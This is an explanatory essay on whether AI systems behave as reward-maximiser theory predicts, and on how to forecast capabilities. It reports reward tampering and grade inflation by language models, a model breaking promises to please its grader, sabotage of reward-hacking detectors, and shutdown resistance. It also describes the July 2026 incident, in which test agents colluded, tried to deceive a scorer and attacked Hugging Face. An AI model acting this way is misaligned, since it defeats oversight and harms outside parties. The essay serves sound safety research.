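All the arguments about tampering require an agent that can predict the consequences of unusual actions. In 2014, Muehlhauser and Hibbard forecast that future systems would learn models of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, proves a version of this forecast. It shows that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can extract that model.

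The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as "go to the kitchen, then the library, then the kitchen again", and acts to achieve it. Its competence is how close its chance of success comes to the best possible chance, for every goal up to a certain number of steps. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent plans, or that it was designed or trained in a particular way.

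A simplified case shows how the extraction works. Suppose an office door sticks and opens on 30% of attempts, and engineers want to find out whether the robot knows this. They give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left, then try the door ten times and have it open at most k times; or
- turn right, then try the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first turn shows which result it has chosen. With k = 2, the door opens more than twice with probability 62%, so a perfectly competent robot turns right. With k = 3, the door opens at most three times with probability 65%, so it turns left. The engineers can estimate the door's chance of opening from the value of k at which the robot switches. A switch between 2 and 3 means the chance is between about 26% and 35%. With a thousand attempts and a switch between 299 and 300, the range narrows to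 29.96% to 30.06%.

Even if the robot is imperfect, as long as its chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible, the thousand attempts still place the door's chance of opening between about 29.9% and 30.2%. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, the engineers can recover all the probabilities that govern the environment. The example also shows why more demanding goals require a more accurate model. A robot that could handle only ten attempts would need only a rough idea of how often the door opens, and one with single-step goals would need to know only which action is most likely to work.

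This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because "world model" here means only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's rules. The agent may not store those rules in any recognisable form or use them to imagine the future. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for a wide range of things, including video generators and simulators that an agent learns.

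The result also assumes that the agent does well at every goal of a given length, including strange ones about counting how often a door opens. A system that is excellent at useful tasks might fail at those. Some of the other assumptions may be easier to relax. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims the same result for agents that see only part of their environment.

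Even so, the theorem strengthens the 2014 argument considerably. Some developers have hoped to build general agents by "model-free" methods, which avoid the difficulties of learning a model of the world. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a sufficiently general agent will contain such a model even if its developers didn't design one. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's premise then follows from the kind of competence developers want, whatever method they use. The theorem doesn't establish that future agents will need to explore, since they might learn the model from data collected by people or other machines.

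An agent that is competent at goals involving its own camera must also have information about what happens when something covers the lens. That removes one reason to think it would never discover that it could cover the lens with a cloth, but it doesn't give the agent a motive to do so. The theorem applies equally to an agent that ignores its reward and one that maximises it.

Extraction could also help with verification. Engineers can't write out in advance the model that a future robot will learn, but once the robot exists, they could query it to recover its model of the office and compare that with the real office. They would have to describe the office's states themselves to write the queries, so the recovered model would leave out anything their description left out.

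## Have trained systems behaved as the theory predicted?

The theorems about reward maximisers apply to a trained system only if it chooses its actions as a reward maximiser would. The office robot might collect a high score thousands of times in training without ever acting in order to raise it. People have to find out by experiment whether a trained model belongs to the class that a theorem describes, because nobody can yet calculate the answer. Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of agents, told the interviewer Will Petillo that there is no good theory of why deep learning works, or even a mathematical description of the kinds of hypothesis that neural networks learn.

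### Does training make reward the goal?

Alex Turner, who proved several of the theorems on power-seeking, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect it to. Training can strengthen only what the system has done. Suppose the office robot has a one-in-a-million chance of hanging the cloth over its lens on each attempt, and training lasts 10,000 attempts. The chance that it ever hangs the cloth there is only about 1%. If it never does, it leaves training with a habit of mopping, even though covering the lens would have scored higher.

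Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser if it reliably took the reward and left the pizza when it could have only one. An agent can earn a lot of reward without meeting this definition.

In 2023 Turner added that his essay concerns "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which strengthen actions the system has already tried. Critics had cited systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches possible moves for those most likely to win. The theorems describe a system much better if it uses a model of the world to look for the plan with the highest predicted reward, because such a system can find the cloth without having tried it.

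Language models also start reinforcement learning with knowledge that the robot lacks, because they have already read about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. If a model sometimes thinks about what a grader wants, and scores better when it does, training will strengthen that way of thinking. Turner had argued that a system couldn't come to aim for reward early in training because it wouldn't know that reward existed. He has accepted the point about language models, though he still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser on its own.

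### One agent or many services?

Eric Drexler questioned whether anybody needs to build the agents in the theorems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI could reach very high ability as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with bounded resources. A service that people judge on one translation and then switch off has little to gain from guarding its reward for years.

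In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that customers would prefer systems that act over systems that only advise, and that a system which chooses its own actions can also learn better. AI companies have since built agents that work on one task for days, as his argument suggests they would.

Services might also combine into something that behaves like a larger agent. Drexler thought developers could readily prevent such collusion, for instance by using systems that differ in design, knowledge and purpose. His argument therefore depends on both how narrow each service is and how developers set the services up.

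### Models that can raise their own reward

Denison and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of reward tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, first by flattering users' political views and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave it a task in which it could rewrite the code that calculated its reward, and it did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

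The model sometimes tampered, which suggests that a model can go from small cheats to tampering that its training never rewarded. But a model that valued reward above everything else, and understood what it could do, would have tampered almost every time, so the result is evidence against treating this model as a reward maximiser.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made tampering much easier. They first proved that an optimal agent always manipulates its reward if doing so earns the maximum at every step and honest work earns less. Ring and Orseau made a similar argument about the delusion box.

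The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit sums and summarise news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In the first version, an outside measure set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality of the summaries, measured by overlap in wording with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. When outside marking set the reward, both were about 0.20. For summaries, the average grade exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so the link to reward explains 0.37 of the gap. The models were overconfident even without that link, although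 the overlap measure also gives low scores to good summaries that use different words.

Africa and Ting found less inflation on film reviews, about 0.20, and suggest that models are more likely to manipulate the grade when the task is ambiguous. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because inflation is the average grade minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate by more than 0.20, even if it always gives itself full marks.

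The models did what the proof predicts for an optimal agent, but this doesn't show that reward was their goal. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's essay covers. A model is likely to give itself a high grade by chance, and training then makes it more likely to do so again. Mistral also kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so it hadn't given up the task in favour of the grade.

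### Testing what the model is aiming for

To test whether a model is acting out of habit or pursuing reward, researchers can change what it believes will earn reward and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

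They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents written to look like ordinary articles and papers. In one set of documents, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's answers) rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Putting these claims in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved them or realised it was taking a test.

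Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral preferences about programming style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over other authorities as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership,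 or either of them against a fictional EU law, so training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

The team checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that this training raised the gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The training had much less effect on the gap in Kimi K2.5, which had also learned to reward-hack less strongly.

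This is the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can move a language model towards the class the theorems describe. It doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, adds that several motives close to reward-seeking may be just as plausible and carry different risks. The promise test also gave the models no way to alter the grader, so it couldn't show whether a model that follows a grader would tamper with it.

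Work at Anthropic shows that rewards alone don't determine what a model learns. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat. Without any training to do so, it also began cooperating with malicious users, and when researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. But much of this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable. Cheating received the same reward either way, so a theory based only on the reward would not predict the difference.

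### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It started tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

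For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

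Within hours, the agents had worked out the secret strings without breaking into the programs. They could have submitted the strings and received full marks, but they had read the research paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI wasn't running any such check. The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive or interfere with the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

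METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records of other agents' attempts were the main motive for about 30. These figures are uncertain because AI agents did the classification, and METR had no time to check it in detail. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

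OpenAI, with a different emphasis, describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. The disagreement affects how well the incident fits the theory, because studying the scorer to deceive it is much closer to reward tampering than looking up an answer, which is ordinary cheating.

### An interest in reward or a learned habit?

The agents' false belief about the scorer is some evidence that they were aiming for its approval. If they had just had a habit of submitting any answer they found, they would have submitted the strings. Instead, they changed their plans to suit what they thought the scorer would check. Højmark and colleagues measure this kind of sensitivity. One agent considered interfering with the scoring process but dropped the plan because it estimated that interfering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%.

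OpenAI also found evidence that the agents were repeating what had worked in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Such cheating and attempts to explore systems beyond the task both increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Agents had been leaving one another improvised messages during training since May, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing also increased. An agent can repeat behaviour that training has strengthened without having a general desire for reward.

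Both explanations could be true, because training may have strengthened the model's habit of reasoning about what a scorer will reward. Researchers could try to separate them by changing the research model's beliefs about the scorer and running it again. But METR couldn't query that model, and its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

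The incident also shows a weakness in the services view. Each agent had its own task and a limited budget, as one of Drexler's services would. But nearly all were copies of the same model, so they lacked the differences he relied on to prevent collusion. His proposal may still work with more varied systems and narrower tasks.

### Behaviour the theory did not predict

Many of these agents did not behave as a pure maximiser of its own reward would have. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, so that others could learn from the result. Many of the volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." So they had little to lose, but a reward maximiser would still have had no reason to help, because helping would not have increased its reward.

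Ethical objections also occasionally affected what the agents did. One agent could email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others whether it should. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first appeared to accept this, although both were using systems that agents had broken into. METR found that such objections rarely limited the agents' actions, but a reward maximiser would have had no reason to raise or heed them unless they affected its score.

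The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their surroundings. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so a prediction based only on its training would miss this difference.

Self-preservation is harder to judge from the incident because the test didn't threaten agents with shutdown for doing their work. Schlatter and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave leading models simple problems and warned them of a coming shutdown. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could continue, up to 97% of the time in certain versions of the test. The rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. This fits Omohundro's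 argument that an agent can't finish its task while it is off, but it doesn't show a general drive to survive.

| Prediction | What the theory requires | What researchers observed | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | The agent chooses plans by the reward signal they will produce, can influence that signal and expects to gain by it | Small models inflated grades that set their own reward. The July agents tried to deceive the scorer. The model in the 2024 test almost never rewrote its reward. | Close for self-grading, partial elsewhere |
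| Self-preservation | The agent expects to achieve more by continuing than by stopping | Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Some July agents agreed to end their own runs to help others. | Partial in shutdown tests, absent in the July incident |
| Acquiring resources | More resources improve the agent's chances, and it looks far enough ahead to use them | Of 100 agents in the attack, 66 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Activity fell when many runs ended and the attack produced little of use. | Partial |

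The fall in activity is weak evidence against an open-ended pursuit of resources, because we can't tell how many agents would have continued if their runs hadn't ended. The agents did collect credentials and computer access they had no immediate use for, because these might help the group. But they worked for days, while the theorems about power mostly concern agents that care about a distant future.

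### What would count as a failed prediction?

An experiment can't refute a correctly proved theorem, but it can refute the claim that a particular trained system belongs to the theorem's class. If researchers decided that every model that didn't tamper was outside the class, the theory would fit any result. They therefore need to test separately whether a model belongs to the class, before giving it a chance to tamper.

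Researchers could first measure how strongly a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader. They could then give it a way to alter its reward, make sure it understands the consequences, and vary how much reward it gets for honest work. The prediction fails if the models whose behaviour follows those beliefs most closely tamper no more often than others. It also fails if raising the reward for honest work doesn't change how often models tamper, because the theory implies that an agent already getting nearly the maximum reward has less reason to risk tampering.

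Turner has proposed a demanding threshold for abandoning his own view. After ordinary training, a system would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal. None of the experiments described here meets all of these conditions. The late version of o3 comes close on one, since it broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader would reward that. However, it didn't tamper with anything.

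### Did anyone foresee these results?

In 2011, Ring and Orseau described agents that manipulate their own reward. This was a real prediction of the kind of behaviour, because it came long before anyone trained a language model by reinforcement learning. Africa and Ting also derived grade inflation before reporting their experiment, although their set-up made it hard for the prediction to fail.

The July incident is a much weaker success for the theory, because nobody had derived that hundreds of copies of a model would organise themselves, or that some would give up their own chances for the group. The results about reward maximisers mostly concern a single agent, and people applied them to the incident only after it happened.

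The most specific warning came on 27 June, when a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board in the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The theory gave them a reason to ask what the agents were trying to gain, though they couldn't have used it to predict what the agents would do two weeks later.

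## Can future systems be forecast from measurements of current ones?

Forecasters who want numbers and dates usually start from data instead of theorems. They measure many systems, look for a pattern and extend it to future ones. They may not know why the pattern holds, so they have to assume it will continue.

### Training compute and error

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a better model has a lower loss. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls in a regular way as the amount of computation used in training (the compute) grows. The relationship is roughly

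loss = k × C^(−0.05)

where C is the compute and k is a constant. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A developer that measures a loss of 3.00 with one unit of compute and 2.67 with ten can expect about 2.38 with a hundred. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

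People care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and ability can change much more abruptly. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. The error rate per step falls tenfold each time, but a tester who records only finished tasks will see almost no success at first and then a sudden jump.

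### Trends in ability

Forecasters can also extrapolate ability directly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% time horizon of leading models, the length of task they can complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate, so a model that completed 50-minute tasks half the time would complete tasks of only about 10 minutes 80% of the time. Models also did much worse on "messier" tasks, so the trend best describes well-structured ones.

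In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend with more tasks and new testing software. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 131 days by the new method and every 165 days by the old one. The two estimates used mostly the same models, so the change in method probably caused much of the difference.

AISI tracks a similar quantity for cyberattacks, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The table combines AISI's estimates, from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with METR's.

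| What doubles | Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 50% success (METR, original tasks) | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Software tasks, 50% success (METR, original tasks) | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Software tasks, 50% success (METR, new tasks) | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Software tasks, 80% success (METR's data, AISI's calculation) | Since late 2024, without Claude Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
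| Cyber tasks, 80% success (AISI) | As estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber tasks, 80% success (AISI) | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Small differences in doubling time matter a lot after a few years. A one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours in two years if it doubles every seven months, and to about 48 hours if it doubles every 131 days.

The research organisation Epoch AI has a broader measure, the Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number so that the top score can keep rising after models have mastered any one benchmark. The top score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026.

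### Rare failures in a larger deployment

A developer whose model passed 1,000 tests may want to know how it will behave when people send it a million requests. The 3/n formula gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, because it treats each test as a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same tests by measuring how close the model came to failing each one.

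A language model's output is partly random, so a request it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer to a given request its elicitation probability, p. They can often find p without repeated tries by calculating the probability the model assigns to a specific harmful answer.

They then turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests. For many kinds of random quantity, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three known patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. If only one request in n scores above ψ, then

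ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Since a is negative, rearranging gives

−ln p(n) = c × n^(−k)

where k = −1/a, c = e^(b/a), and p(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. They use p(n) as the forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

Suppose p(100) is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and p(1,000) is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Sending ten times as many requests multiplied the exponent by 2/3, and the formula implies that every further tenfold increase does the same.

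| Requests | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test set |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test set |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer that took one answer to each of its 1,000 test requests would almost certainly have seen no failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across four models and a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error over that range was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low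 may release an unsafe model. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set up the model as, say, a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one. Answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

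The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Attackers who learn from their failures will break this assumption, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The method also forecasts how the same model will behave with more use, so it has no data to extrapolate from when the developer replaces that model.

### Matching abilities to tasks

An average score on a benchmark doesn't show which questions a model will get right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, later published in *Nature*), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to predict success on each question. They rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally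 was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for arithmetic.

GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the team then tested 15 models on them. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0, we can expect the model to fail because its second ability is too low.

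To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. A program's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A program that guessed at random would score 0.5. The table compares these programs with two that worked from the wording of the questions.

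| Questions to predict | Ratings of demands | Language model trained on the wording | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings hold up best on unfamiliar material, where developers most need predictions. But predictions for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, were among those that worsened most, falling from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this difficulty to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

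*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of a study its researchers worked on, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The closest figure in the 2025 preprint is a ranking score of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions and applies to tasks the program had already seen.

This method predicts how an existing model will perform on new tasks, not how a new model will behave, because each prediction program learns from the results of a single model. The ability scales could help with future models if abilities grew smoothly with size, but Zhou and colleagues found only marginal gains between the two largest models in each of two families. Models that write out their reasoning before answering, even small ones, made clear gains in logic and in understanding minds. A forecast based on size alone would have missed these gains. The scales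 also measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do, though Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for safety.

### How forecasts have done

A straight line has forecast Epoch's index well. The record was 144.6 on 31 March 2025 and 150.0 when GPT-5 appeared on 7 August. Extending the line through those two points would have given a forecast of 158.7 for 5 March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released that day, scored 158.6. A match this close was partly luck, since the scores are uncertain by two or three points either way. Even a correct forecast of the index doesn't show which tasks the model can do, because no particular task corresponds to 158.7 points.

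METR's seven-month trend did much worse over about the same period. METR first estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to about 2.7 hours a year later. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Even if the true horizon were only 6 hours, the forecast would have been less than half of it.

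Within three months, AISI revised its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests also couldn't show how far above the trends the two models were, because only six tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

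AISI's estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model, so it looked stable before the next two models arrived. This check could show whether one odd result had distorted the past trend, but not whether the trend would continue. AISI says explicitly that its curve is not a prediction, but anyone who planned cyber defences around it would have been too slow.

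Expert judgement hasn't been a reliable substitute. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, gives the median expert forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems.

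The size of that miss is uncertain. A reader commented below the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and three different problems in total. With five successes in 15, the model's success rate on such problems in general could be from about 12% to 62%. But the survey question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the 2026 forecast was wrong even if GPT-5.2 was lucky. In earlier work, the Forecasting Research Institute had also found that experts, and forecasters with strong records, underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

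In all of these misses, AI progress was faster than the forecast. Correcting for this by assuming that every trend will speed up would be risky, because the cases come from a few years and a few kinds of task. AISI measures its faster trend from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, which suggests that a change in training methods can alter the slope. To know when the slope will change again, forecasters would have to predict the next such change in training, which they can't do from the old data points.

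### What interpretability might add

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a neural network has learned and which parts carry them out. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that accurately predicting how a model will behave in new circumstances is difficult, and perhaps impossible, without understanding its internals. They hope interpretability will make it possible to predict how models behave in untested situations and which abilities will appear during training.

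Researchers have found that in several chat models, one direction in the network's internal values largely controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. Others then searched for inputs that suppress this direction, which is a way to find jailbreaks before attackers do. A more ambitious idea is to list every component of a network. If none of them had anything to do with biological weapons, the model probably couldn't explain how to make one, whatever the prompt. This conclusion would be much broader than any a red team can draw, but it requires a complete list, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to divide a network into parts.

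Researchers working on the second kind of prediction look for internal changes that accompany new abilities. One example is the formation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Models get better at learning from examples in their prompts at the same point in training. If researchers could recognise such mechanisms as they form, they might be able to forecast a jump in ability that a curve fitted to past scores would miss.

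Sharkey and colleagues also report evidence that fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, mostly strengthens or hides what the model can already do. Tests may therefore miss an ability that a user could restore with little effort. Finding that ability inside the network would give the developer a warning that trends in test scores do not provide.

These are mostly hopes, as the review concludes that interpretability has so far produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice. Most of the research has covered three families of models, and Sharkey and colleagues don't know how much of it will apply to others. They describe a hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and mechanisms. If this is true, studying today's models could teach us about later ones, including ones with different designs. Otherwise, researchers will have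 to start again with each new kind of network.

### Trends and theorems

Extrapolation can estimate when a change will come and how large it will be, which a theorem about a class of agents can't. Ring and Orseau's 2011 argument, for example, gave no way to predict whether agents that manipulate their own observations would appear in 2015 or 2050. AISI's trends underestimated the speed of progress, but they still gave governments reason to expect large changes within months rather than decades.

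However, researchers can't extrapolate a behaviour they haven't measured. In 2011 there was no record of language models tampering with their rewards, so a forecaster had no data to extrapolate. Researchers can use theory to decide what to start measuring. Two of the behaviours that Jones and colleagues tested for, power-seeking and self-preservation, are close to the drives that Omohundro described in 2008. Jones and colleagues forecast the rates of these behaviours, which Omohundro's argument could not provide.

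A forecast based on a trend will be wrong if the trend doesn't continue, even if every measurement was accurate. Predictions from a theorem don't depend on past trends continuing, but they apply only to systems that meet the theorem's assumptions.

Used together, they could sometimes give a warning with an estimated date. The office robot gets more reward from covering its lens only if it plans more than 50 steps ahead. Suppose today's version plans 10 steps ahead and that number doubles every six months. It will pass 50 in about 14 months, or in about 28 months if it doubles once a year. For real systems, the right measurement is hard to get. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks, not how far ahead a model plans.

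## How can the three approaches support one safety decision?

Even with a forecast that the office robot will plan more than 50 steps ahead within 14 months, its makers still have to decide whether to build that version. Engineers in several safety-critical industries write a safety case before such a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AISI's definition also covers training, since a model can do harm before release.

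### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this robot is safe enough to work at night in these fifty offices". As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, engineers break the top claim into smaller claims that would together establish it. They break those down further until each one rests on evidence, such as a measurement, an experiment or a proof. They also write down their assumptions, such as that nobody is in the offices at night. Anyone who doubts the top claim can then look for the claim or assumption they reject.

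Testing cannot replace the safety argument when the required failure rate is as low as a passenger aircraft's, because no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the higher the stakes, the more of the evidence has to come from analysing how the system works, with tests in a supporting role.

They think nobody can yet do that analysis for machine learning, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would instead trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components, such as shields, that check what it does.

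Engineers have to think of a hazard before they can guard against it. One established method is to ask, for each of a system's outputs, what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding "is a lie" to the list for AI. They also note that engineers may have little experience to guide this search when a system does something new. Results about classes of agents can suggest hazards to consider. For example, Ring and Orseau's work gave engineers a reason to ask what would happen if a system wrote its own score.

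Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe:

- Inability: it couldn't cause one even without safeguards.
- Control: it couldn't cause one with the safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. Inability arguments rest mainly on tests of what a system can do, and AISI considered such tests sufficient for the models that existed when it began planning safety cases. Proofs are most useful for control arguments, because engineers can verify some safeguards without understanding the model. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, and Clymer and colleagues think that justifying it for advanced systems will probably require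 fundamental research advances.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

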